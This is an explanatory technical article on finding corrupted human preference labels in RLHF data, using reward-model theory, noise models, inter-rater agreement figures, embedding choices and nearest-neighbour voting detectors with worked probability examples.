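# Detecting corrupted human preference labels through smoothness over learned embeddings

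## Preference labels, reward models and what counts as a corrupted label

Developers of large language models use human judgements to teach a model which responses people prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Some of the recorded choices are wrong. A rater may click the wrong response, for example, or answer a different question from the one the developers meant to ask. These corrupted labels are hard to find because there is no answer key. One family of methods checks each label against those that raters gave to similar comparisons, and flags it as suspect if it contradicts them. These methods measure similarity using the vectors that a trained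 network computes for each text.

### From a comparison to a reward

Preference data is made up of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. Developers collect these pairs in different ways. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the early instruction-following model InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 labels, and one mistake in the ranking can corrupt several of them.

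The widely reused HH-RLHF dataset, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), contains choices that Anthropic's raters made during live conversations with a model. At each turn, raters picked the more helpful and honest of two responses or, when their task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference, then treated every remaining label as binary.

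A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), the reward of response y to prompt x. The link between two rewards and one human choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 becomes 0.5, and a large positive difference comes close to 1. Put the other way round, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write it, the reward difference is the log odds that A wins. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss small, on average, over the dataset:

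loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the response that the label marks as the winner and y_l is the loser.

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the recorded label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. The loss is also steeper when the label favours B (a slope of 0.73 against 0.27), so the contradicting label pushes the rewards about 2.7 times as hard as the confirming one. A flipped label on an easy pair therefore influences a training step more than a correct label, although Shen and colleagues found that accuracy barely drops until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped.

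If A is predicted to win 73 times in 100, B should win the other 27, so a label favoring B is less expected but not necessarily wrong.

### Embeddings and the smoothness idea

The obvious way to check a label is to ask another person to judge the same comparison, but the developers mostly did not do this. In the summary project, most comparisons went to one rater, and only 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. A detector (any procedure that scores or marks labels as probably corrupted) therefore usually has to use evidence from other comparisons, so it needs a way to identify which comparisons are similar.

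An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a trained network uses to represent a text, here a prompt with a response. Texts that the network handles in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses the last hidden state, the final internal vector before a language model chooses its next word, which has 4,096 entries in the Llama models it discusses. Shen and colleagues took their embeddings from a small separate model built for sentences and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By that measure, HH-RLHF has many more pairs of near-identical responses than UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated responses and labels. A comparison involves two embeddings, and subtracting the second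 from the first gives a difference vector, which represents the whole comparison as a single point.

Smoothness is the assumption that the correct preference changes little between comparisons that are close together in the embedding space. If the labels on nineteen of a comparison's twenty nearest neighbours favour the response that admits uncertainty, but its own label favours the confident guess, that label is worth checking. The assumption may not hold, since an embedding can place two comparisons close together even when any careful rater would judge them differently.

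### Four reasons for an unexpected label

Researchers have classified the reasons raters disagree in several ways. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts disagreements about toxic comments into four categories: differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and "true" randomness. According to *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), earlier lists began with the rater, the data and the context, and later added rater error and a badly specified labelling scheme. For preference labels, the useful division is between slips or inattention, misunderstandings of the task, near-ties, and different but considered preferences.

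In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded what each of the three raters per pair uncovered. Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, and those who re-read text agreed with each other more. But a rater who skips half of a response may be careless or may have seen immediately that the response was bad, and the recording cannot distinguish the two.

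Misunderstanding is harder to detect, because the rater may be working carefully. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) included outputs that a model had written for a different input. These should score lower for relevance but not for fluency, yet raters had trouble separating such criteria from their overall impression. A rater asked which response is more accurate may report which one they liked. A simpler mistake could occur in HH-RLHF, because its two halves used nearly the same screen but asked opposite questions. A rater who kept choosing the nicer response in the "more harmful" half would reverse those labels.

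Near-ties are common. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split 22 raters 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. An even split can also come from two groups with firm but opposite preferences, so a rater who reverses their own choice is better evidence of a near-tie. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When they had first called a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, a result that random choice could easily produce. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs rated "much better".

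Raters who understand the task and pay attention can still disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. They then hand-coded samples of these pairs for the likely cause. Length came up most often (38% and 44%), formatting and underspecified prompts were also frequent, and they concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, rather than mistakes by raters. A coder may find a sensible reason for preferring the longer answer, but that doesn't show that the dissenting rater had that reason.

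A label is corrupted if it differs from what the rater would choose if they understood the task and paid attention. Slips and misunderstandings can produce corrupted labels. A label on a near-tie is not corrupted, because an attentive rater has no settled choice for it to contradict. A label that reports a considered minority preference is not corrupted either. Genuine disagreement occurs when raters give different labels and each correctly reports their own considered preference.

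Not everyone would define corruption by the rater's own considered choice, because people disagree about what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. If raters extend the designers' judgement, a considered preference that the designers reject is an error, and the designers may overrule it. Coyne places InstructGPT here, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and preferred raters who agreed with them. If raters speak for a community or hold authority, the same label is part of what the developers set out to collect, and removing it defeats the purpose. Defining corruption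 by considered choice leans towards treating raters this way. A team that wants its raters to reproduce house policy can still run a detector, but some of the labels it corrects will be dissent, and the team should decide beforehand how to handle those.

The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Anthropic noticed that its raters often preferred responses containing dead links. It had told them that lying isn't helpful, but had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Whether those labels are corrupted depends on whether attending to the task included clicking the links, which the instructions do not specify.

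### Two models of noise

For their theoretical analysis, Im and Li use two noise models, which both start from a clean dataset and a true reward r*.

In an ε-mislabeled dataset, every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the prompt and the responses contain. In this model ε is the flip rate, the share of labels that corruption has reversed. In an ω-uncertain dataset, the label is a random draw that favours the truly better response with probability σ((r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)) / ω). A larger ω brings every label closer to a coin toss. With ω = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the true reward in place of the learned one. The difference shows when the margin in true reward varies:

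| Margin in true reward | Reversed labels, ε = 0.2 | Reversed labels, ω = 1 | Reversed labels, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 38% |
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 12% |

Random flips model slips, and reward-margin sampling models near-ties. Random flips are easier to detect with a method that relies on neighbours. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, most labels in any large enough neighbourhood are still correct, so the reversed ones stand out. Under ω-uncertainty, the reversed labels concentrate where the margin is small, and neighbouring labels there also disagree with each other.

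Im and Li's clean data is nearly smooth by construction. They place the embeddings in two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, and every point in a cluster has the same correct preference. To support this, they report that embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B have an average cosine similarity of 0.956 with the mean of their own cluster. This figure measures how tight each cluster is, not how far apart the two are. It also comes from short statements expressing or rejecting a persona's views, which are tidier than open-ended comparisons of two essays.

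Neither model accounts for annotators' misunderstandings, which can reverse a whole class of labels regardless of margin. Both also assume a single true reward, so they can only treat a minority preference as noise, even if it is carefully considered.

### Agreement rates, and why they are not error rates

Papers on noisy preferences often open with an agreement rate. The figures in the table come from the papers that collected the data, except those for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which come from the 2024 analysis of their individual labels. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

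| Year | Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other, training data | 72% |
| 2020 | Same | Raters with researchers, one subset of pairs | 77% ± 2 |
| 2020 | Same | Researchers with each other, same subset | 73% ± 4 |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training raters with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
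| 2022 | Same | Held-out raters with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with raters | About 63% |
| 2024 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MultiPref | Raters with each other | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| 2024 | Same, HelpSteer2 | Raters with each other | Weighted kappa 0.389 |

Papers can change what these numbers mean when they cite them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic for rater consistency of 60 to 70%, but Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between raters and its own researchers. The paper also says that noise corrupts 20 to 40% of open preference data. One of its sources, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), counts a label as noisy when it disagrees with a reference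 such as an expert's choice. Only one entry in its list of noise rates is for human raters (19 to 37%, credited to Zheng and colleagues, 2023). The rest are for AI judges and reward models.

Agreement between raters depends heavily on what developers ask them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, where guessing gives 25%. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. Agreement also depends on the pairs being compared. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can reveal mistakes, but it can also pressure dissenters into agreeing. In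 *TaP* (2025), human agreement approached 80% on 300 samples.

The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine whether raters disagree because they make mistakes, because the responses are tied, or because they consistently prefer different things. If every pair had one right answer and each rater missed it independently with probability e, two raters would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would then imply an e of about 16%, well below the 27% obtained by treating the disagreement rate as the error rate. But agreement would also be about 72.6% if raters never made mistakes and 55% of pairs were exact ties on which they chose at random.

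Gao and colleagues' calibration suggests the same. They simulated raters who sample their choices according to reward margin, and tuned the temperature, which corresponds to ω, until the labels contradicted their reference reward model at a chosen rate. A temperature of 1 falls between their settings for 20 and 25% noise on Reddit summaries, and between those for 25 and 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. If the reference scores can be treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, an ideal Bradley-Terry rater who never makes a mistake would appear to mislabel 20 to 30% of pairs.

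High agreement among raters does not guarantee that their labels are correct either. If every rater prefers the response with the dead link, their shared mistake raises the agreement rate.

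## Choosing embeddings in which similar comparisons lie close together

Every neighbourhood method depends on which comparisons it treats as similar. A preference pair contains a prompt and two responses, so a team has to decide what to embed. It then has to choose which network should produce the vectors.

### What to embed

An embedding of the prompt alone captures the topic of a pair, so it places two questions about tax law close together. But it gives every pair with the same prompt the same vector, regardless of which response is better. Embedding the prompt together with each response gives two vectors per pair, φ(x, A) and φ(x, B). Reward models start from vectors of this kind, as Sun, Shen and Ton explain in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). Comparing pairs then requires combining the two vectors, either by concatenating them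 or by subtracting one from the other.

| What the team embeds | Effect of swapping the responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | None | Contains nothing about the responses |
| Prompt with each response | The two vectors trade places | Each vector covers half of the comparison |
| Both vectors joined | The point moves elsewhere in the space | One comparison has two unrelated-looking positions |
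| Difference vector | The vector changes sign | Loses the position of the two responses |

The difference vector fits a linear reward exactly. Write d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, r = w·φ. Then

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = w·φ(x, A) − w·φ(x, B) = w·d

and the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is σ(w·d). As Sun and colleagues point out, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference, a version of the model that dates from 1973. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, read w as a direction in the embedding space. If the vector from the rejected response to the chosen one points along w, the label fits the preference that w describes, and if it points the other way, the label contradicts it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses the same subtraction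 for choices about moral dilemmas, films and wines as well as for responses from language models.

### Swapping the responses

The order in which a dataset stores the two responses is usually arbitrary. Let y be +1 if the label favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. Swapping the responses turns d into −d and y into −y, so (d, y) and (−d, −y) record the same judgement. But the cosine similarity between d and −d is −1, the lowest possible value, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour search based on cosine similarity would treat the two versions of one comparison as maximally dissimilar.

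Take a toy embedding with two entries, one for candour and one for detail:

| Pair | d | Recorded winner | y | y·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | First | +1 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (−2.8, −1.2) | Second | −1 | (2.8, 1.2) |
| 3 | (3.1, 0.8) | Second | −1 | (−3.1, −0.8) |

As stored, pairs 1 and 2 look like opposites, although both raters chose the more candid and detailed response. Multiplying d by y gives an oriented vector, z = yd, which always points from the rejected response to the chosen one. Swapping the two responses leaves z unchanged, because (−y)(−d) = yd. The z vectors for pairs 1 and 2 point the same way, and the one for pair 3 points the opposite way.

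We can therefore check the label on pair i against its k nearest neighbours, the other pairs j with the largest absolute cosine similarity between d_i and d_j. A neighbour supports the label if z_i·z_j is positive and contradicts it if z_i·z_j is negative. This works because z_i·z_j = y_i y_j (d_i·d_j), which is positive when the difference vectors point the same way and the labels match, or when the vectors point in opposite directions and the labels differ. Neighbour agreement is the share of the k neighbours that support the label.

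The search for neighbours has to ignore the labels. If a team searches over oriented vectors, a flipped label moves the pair to the opposite side of the space, where its nearest neighbours will nearly always agree with the wrong label, so the detector will flag almost nothing. Centring the oriented vectors, a routine step in many analyses, also does damage because it subtracts their average, which is the typical direction from rejected to chosen.

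Cosine similarity ignores the length of the difference vector d, so the check is unreliable when the two responses are almost identical, as many are in HH-RLHF. In those cases d is very short, and minor differences in wording determine its direction. A team can set a minimum length for d and skip the check for comparisons that fall below it.

### What subtraction loses

With a linear reward, the correct winner depends only on which side of the plane w·d = 0 the difference vector d lies. If two difference vectors separated by an angle θ have different correct winners, the plane passes between them, so both lie within θ of it. For vectors of a given length, the reward margin is smaller closer to the plane, so neighbours with opposite correct labels should mostly be near-ties.

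In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies within about one degree of any given hyperplane. Real embeddings are far from random, but geometry alone guarantees very little about a neighbour 30 degrees away.

When the reward isn't linear, two comparisons can have the same difference vector and opposite correct labels. Suppose the ideal answer is 300 words long and the reward falls as the length moves away from 300 in either direction. Adding 100 words then improves a 100-word answer but makes a 400-word answer worse, even though the difference in length is the same.

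The prompt can disappear in the same way. If an embedding were the exact sum of a prompt part and a response part, subtraction would remove the prompt entirely. The difference between a refusal and a full answer would then be the same vector whether the prompt asked how to build a bomb or how to bake bread. Language models mix the prompt into their representation of the response, so in practice the prompt cancels only partly.

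The difference d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) omits where the two responses lie in the embedding space. The midpoint, m = (φ(x, A) + φ(x, B))/2, restores this information and stays the same when the responses are swapped. For a smooth reward, r(x, A) − r(x, B) is approximately ∇r(m)·d, where ∇r(m) is the gradient of the reward at m. Because the gradient can vary with m, good neighbours should have similar midpoints as well as similar differences. Concatenating φ(x, A) and φ(x, B) preserves both. The squared distance between two concatenated vectors equals 2‖m_i − m_j‖² + ½‖d_i − d_j‖², and subtraction keeps only the second term. A detector that uses concatenated vectors should measure the distance with the neighbour's responses in both orders, keep the smaller value, and reverse the neighbour's label if the swapped order gives the smaller distance.

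When an embedding keeps more information, fewer pairs count as close, because they have to match on more things. In the theory that Sun and colleagues develop for neural-network rewards, the upper bound on error shrinks with the number of comparisons n roughly as n^(−s/(s + D)), where D is the number of embedding dimensions and s grows with the smoothness of the reward. With s = 10, the exponent is −1/3 for 20 dimensions and about −0.002 for 4,096. The bound describes a worst case, but it is a reason to look for a small embedding that still separates good responses from bad ones.

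### General text encoders and the problem of wording

Developers train general text encoders for tasks such as search, where two texts on the same subject should get similar vectors. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether such vectors also reflect what people prefer. Its 11 datasets come from surveys and online deliberation platforms, where 1,462 participants wrote opinions and then rated other statements. Each test item was a triplet of a participant's text, a statement they rated higher and one they rated lower. An encoder got a triplet right if it placed the preferred statement closer to the participant's text, so guessing gives 50%.

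The researchers also built 875 hard triplets, in which wording and opinion conflict. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote a real opinion as a paraphrase with the same stance and as a near copy with the opposite stance. One original opinion said that something should stay legal and that religion should stay out of politics. The base encoder gave it a similarity of 0.87 with the near copy, which said "illegal" and allowed religion a place in politics, but only 0.82 with the paraphrase.

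| Encoder | Real ratings | Hard triplets | Real ratings after tuning | Hard triplets after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Blair and colleagues explain the failures by treating cosine similarity as the equally weighted sum of two parts, one from stance and values and the other from topic, wording and style. People who share a view often share vocabulary, so the second part can substitute for the first on ordinary text, but in the hard triplets the two parts conflict.

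The researchers tuned the encoders on synthetic hard triplets, using 750 for sentence-T5-XL. The test triplets came from the same rewriting prompt, so part of the jump to 80.0% may reflect patterns in how GPT-4o rewrites text. The gain of 3.4 points on real ratings better indicates how much tuning helps, though accuracy fell on three of the 11 datasets, including the only one about chatbots.

A simpler method worked better when ratings on the topic itself were available. The researchers left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned a linear map from its vectors to 20 dimensions, separately for each dataset. Distances in the smaller space predicted 77.6% of real ratings and 81.1% of hard triplets. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network lowered these figures to 73.5% and 66.5%.

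One of their variants scored statements by an inner product instead of a distance, so each prediction depended only on the difference between the two statements' embeddings. This variant did just as well on real ratings (77.9%) but dropped to 73.3% on hard triplets. Subtraction may therefore do little harm on ordinary data.

These percentages come from opinions about public issues, with one person's text as the reference point, so they won't carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses. The same weakness probably affects those comparisons, though. For example, if one pair compares "this drug is safe in pregnancy" with a vague answer, and another compares "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy" with the same vague answer, the two difference vectors may be nearly identical even though the correct labels are opposite.

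*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) applies the neighbour assumption to quality ratings of text and raises the same concern about small changes that alter correctness. It addresses this partly by noting that its ratings also cover qualities such as rarity and informativeness. That doesn't help when raters are choosing the factually correct response.

### Hidden states of language models and reward models

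Embeddings can also come from language models, and the evidence for these comes from preference data. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, aimed to label large collections of response pairs from a few hundred human judgements. They ran each prompt and response through a language model, took the hidden state at a middle layer, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on 500 labelled pairs to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. To label a new pair, they scored both responses with the probe and picked the one with the higher score. This is the same as the linear check, because the comparison depends only on the sign of w·d, where w holds the probe's weights.

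On held-out pairs, the probes matched about 58 to 62% of labels in HH-RLHF, 60 to 63% in UltraFeedback and 75 to 80% in Nectar, another preference dataset. Accuracy was highest in the middle-to-late layers, and Galatolo and Beloucif recommend those between one half and two thirds of the way through the network. Choosing between the last token and the average over the response made little difference, but averaging over the prompt as well made the chosen and rejected groups indistinguishable.

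A predictor can match human labels more often than two people agree with each other. If each person independently picked the right answer 75% of the time, two people would agree on 62.5% of pairs, but a perfect predictor would match 75% of the labels. The HH-RLHF result may therefore be further from the ceiling than the researchers suggest when they compare it with Anthropic's 63% agreement rate. For now, treating every contradiction as an error would flag about 40% of HH-RLHF.

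The researchers found that the probe's mistakes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated on pairs whose responses were of similar length. They take these to be the most subjective comparisons. The probe may instead have learned to use length, which cannot help it when the lengths match. Repeated labels could help distinguish these explanations. If raters agree with each other on length-matched pairs as often as on other pairs, the embedding is more likely to be the cause. On Nectar, the mistakes were concentrated on pairs with clear differences in length, and the researchers suggest training on a length-controlled subset where lengths are very uneven.

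The choice of model matters most when the raters are unlike those whose preferences shaped it. Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from culturally diverse participants. In a pretrained model, the average vectors of chosen and rejected responses were clearly separated, but the gap was much smaller or absent in versions that developers had already tuned on mainstream preferences. The pretrained model is therefore the better one to try first with such raters, because the tuned one may not separate the responses they prefer from those they reject.

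Reward models seem the natural choice, since developers train them to predict preferences. Luo and colleagues extracted difference vectors from two open reward models and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. With the smaller model, Gemma-2B-RM, the leading direction was right on 73.5% of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 73.3% for a reward layer trained in the usual way. Another direction was right on 96.4% of comparisons of humour, against 69.0% for the trained layer. Picking the best of 100 directions by their test scores overstates their accuracy, but chance alone would not produce a gap that large. The vectors evidently contain several preferences at once, so a pair may point in the opposite direction from its neighbours because humour decided the preference.

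Reward models can also be sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases in which a reward model reverses its preference after a rewrite that preserves the meaning. Embeddings taken from such a model's hidden states could place two comparisons far apart even though a rater would consider them identical.

### Clusterability, and embeddings that already contain the errors

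The formal version of the smoothness assumption is called clusterability. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) defines a dataset as satisfying k-nearest-neighbour label clusterability if every example has the same true class as its k nearest neighbours. The condition gets harder to meet as k grows. It can hold without anyone knowing the true classes, and examples of one class may form several clusters that are far apart. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) relaxes the definition so that an example and its k nearest neighbours need to share a true class only with probability at least 1 − δ_k. The allowance δ_k covers poor embeddings and examples whose class is inherently uncertain.

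For preference pairs, sharing a class must mean that the correctly oriented vectors satisfy z_i·z_j > 0. Near-ties have no settled orientation, so real preference data will not meet the strict definition. The relaxed definition is also stronger than neighbour voting requires, since a vote only needs most neighbours to match. If each of ten neighbours independently had a 90% chance of matching, all ten would match only 35% of the time, but a majority would almost always match.

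Researchers already apply the clusterability assumption to reward modelling. *CleanRM* (2026) lists it among the assumptions behind methods for estimating flip rates, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) runs one such method on three preference datasets with artificially flipped labels. That experiment created its binary labels by splitting scores at their mean, so it is weak evidence about comparisons between two responses.

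Clusterability depends on how the network learned its vectors. Zhu, Song and Liu trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) until they had almost memorised the labels, then checked how often an image and its two nearest neighbours shared a true class. The share was 99.99% after training on clean labels, about 88 to 89% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and about 78 to 80% when 40% were wrong. The 99.99% figure is inflated because that network had almost memorised the same classes used in the check.

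A reward model trained on the labels being tested poses the same danger. As it memorises a flipped label, the pair's difference vector can move close to those of other pairs with the same label, which makes the flipped label look correct. Zhu, Dong and Liu recommend features from networks trained on other tasks, such as the language model BERT for text. A team that prefers a reward model should check whether its developers trained it on the same dataset, which is a real possibility with public datasets such as HH-RLHF. The team can also train a separate embedding on each half of the data and use each one only on the other half.

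Another option is to learn a small linear map from trusted labels alone, which may not require many labels. Blair and colleagues' map for a single topic began to outperform their general tuned encoder at about 50 labelled triplets. They used the map to predict ratings, so its value for finding corrupted labels remains to be measured.

### Testing smoothness before running a detector

A team can measure the assumption on a trusted subset, a random sample of a few hundred pairs or more that several careful raters have judged again. Selecting only pairs that are easy to agree on would make any embedding look good. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) uses clean data in a similar way, reading the labels around each example to learn the local mix. For preference pairs, the test has five steps:

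1. Put the responses of each pair in random order. Many datasets store the chosen response first, so every label reads "first" and shuffling the labels would change nothing.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of each trusted pair by absolute cosine similarity, excluding pairs from the same prompt or conversation. One rater's ranking of A, B and C produces three pairs with overlapping responses, which will agree with each other however poor the embedding is.
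3. Calculate neighbour agreement using the trusted labels.
4. Reverse each trusted label with probability one half, recalculate, and repeat about 1,000 times. The average will be close to 50%, and the spread shows how high agreement can rise by chance when many pairs share the same neighbours.
5. Repeat the comparison for each topic and for dense and sparse regions, using the distance to the kth neighbour as the measure of density.

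The neighbours used to measure agreement can come from the trusted subset or the whole dataset. Neighbours from a small trusted subset are farther away than those the detector will use, so agreement will probably look too low. Neighbours from the whole dataset are closer, but some of their labels are wrong. If a fraction q of neighbours have matching true labels and a fraction ε of the neighbours' labels are flipped at random, the expected agreement is q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε. With q = 0.85 and ε = 0.2, this is 71%.

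Agreement can vary widely between types of prompt. An average of 70% might combine 85% on factual questions with 52% on poems, where flags would be close to random. Where agreement falls within the range obtained with shuffled labels, the team should leave the labels alone or try another embedding. It should also run the test on length-matched pairs and compare the embedding with a rule that always favours the longer response. If the embedding does no better than the rule, its neighbours may reflect little more than length.

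Comparing several embeddings on the same trusted pairs will favour whichever one happens to suit those pairs, so the team should set some trusted pairs aside and measure the chosen embedding's agreement on them.

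## Flagging a label that its nearest neighbours contradict

The simplest detector flags a preference pair's label if too few of the pair's nearest neighbours support it. The idea is older than learned embeddings. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) recounts that in 1972 Wilson discarded training examples whose labels disagreed with their three nearest neighbours. Researchers have since worked out how many neighbours to use and where to set the threshold, but they have mostly tested the method on photographs. Much of the case for using it on preference pairs still rests on argument.

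### The procedure

A team that has chosen an embedding and tested it on trusted pairs can run the vote in six steps:

1. Put the two responses of every pair in random order, compute the difference vector d, and set aside pairs whose d is too short to have a reliable direction.
2. For each pair, list the other pairs with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it, ignoring all labels. About 50 candidates leave room for the next step.
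3. Remove candidates that share the pair's prompt or conversation, and any near-copies of the pair. Where several of the remaining candidates share a prompt with one another, keep only the closest. Then keep the k nearest.
4. Check whether each neighbour supports the label (z_i·z_j is positive) or contradicts it (z_i·z_j is negative).
5. Add up the votes, giving more weight to closer neighbours, and convert the total into a score.
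6. Flag the label if its score falls below a threshold.

The exclusions in step 3 matter because a near-copy can support a wrong label, for example when the dataset contains the same record twice or one rater made the same mistake on both versions. But a different rater's label on exactly the same comparison is a second opinion on that pair, so the team should analyse it separately instead of counting it as one of the ten neighbours.

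### What ten votes are worth

Suppose the flip rate is 0.2, and a neighbour shares the pair's true answer with probability 0.9. The agreement formula from the test on trusted pairs, q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, then gives the probability that the neighbour's recorded label matches the pair's true answer:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

This is the two-class case of a formula that *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) derived for any number of classes. The formula assumes that errors are scattered at random.

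Let s be the number of neighbours, out of ten, that support the recorded label. If the label is right, each neighbour supports it with probability 0.74. If the label is wrong, each supports it with probability 0.26. Treating the ten votes as independent, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the label is wrong = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.74 / 0.26)^(10 − 2s)

The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the neighbours. The second compares how well the two explanations account for the votes. With three supporters, the odds are 0.25 × 2.85⁴, or about 16.4, which is a probability of 0.94. The probability falls to 0.67 with four supporters and 0.20 with five.

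When the neighbours split five-five, their votes cancel out and the probability that the label is wrong stays at the flip rate. Zhu, Dong and Liu's voting detector breaks such ties at random, but with a flip rate of 0.2 it makes more sense to leave the label alone. The recorded label is also evidence, and here it counts as much as about 1.3 neighbours' votes, because it is right 80% of the time and a neighbour's label matches the true answer only 74% of the time.

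In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 2,000 labels would be wrong. Flagging every label with four or fewer supporting neighbours would catch about 1,819 of them, but would also flag 191 correct labels. Lowering the cut-off to three would reduce these numbers to 1,504 and 36.

The same formula provides weights for step 5. If a neighbour's label matches the true answer with probability m, the neighbour should add log(m / (1 − m)) to the score when its label agrees with the one being checked, and subtract the same amount when it disagrees. We can estimate from the trusted pairs how m falls with distance. If close neighbours share the true answer 95% of the time and distant ones 70% of the time, m is 0.77 for the close ones and 0.62 for the distant ones, so a close neighbour should count about two and a half times as much.

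### When the votes are not independent

Real neighbours are rarely independent. In an extreme case, the ten neighbours are five comparisons that each appear twice with the same label. The four out of ten that support the label being checked then count as only two out of five, and the probability that it is wrong falls from 0.67 to 0.42.

A more common problem is that neighbourhoods vary in quality. The figure of 0.9 could be an average of 80% of neighbourhoods where every neighbour shares the pair's true answer and 20% where only half do. A pair with three supporters may then be in a good neighbourhood with a wrong label, or in a bad neighbourhood with a right or wrong one. The table compares this case with independent votes and with an embedding whose neighbours share the true answer only two thirds of the time. That embedding lowers the match rate from 0.74 to 0.60.

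| Supporters out of ten | Probability label is wrong, independent votes, match rate 0.74 | Same average, two kinds of region | Independent votes, match rate 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

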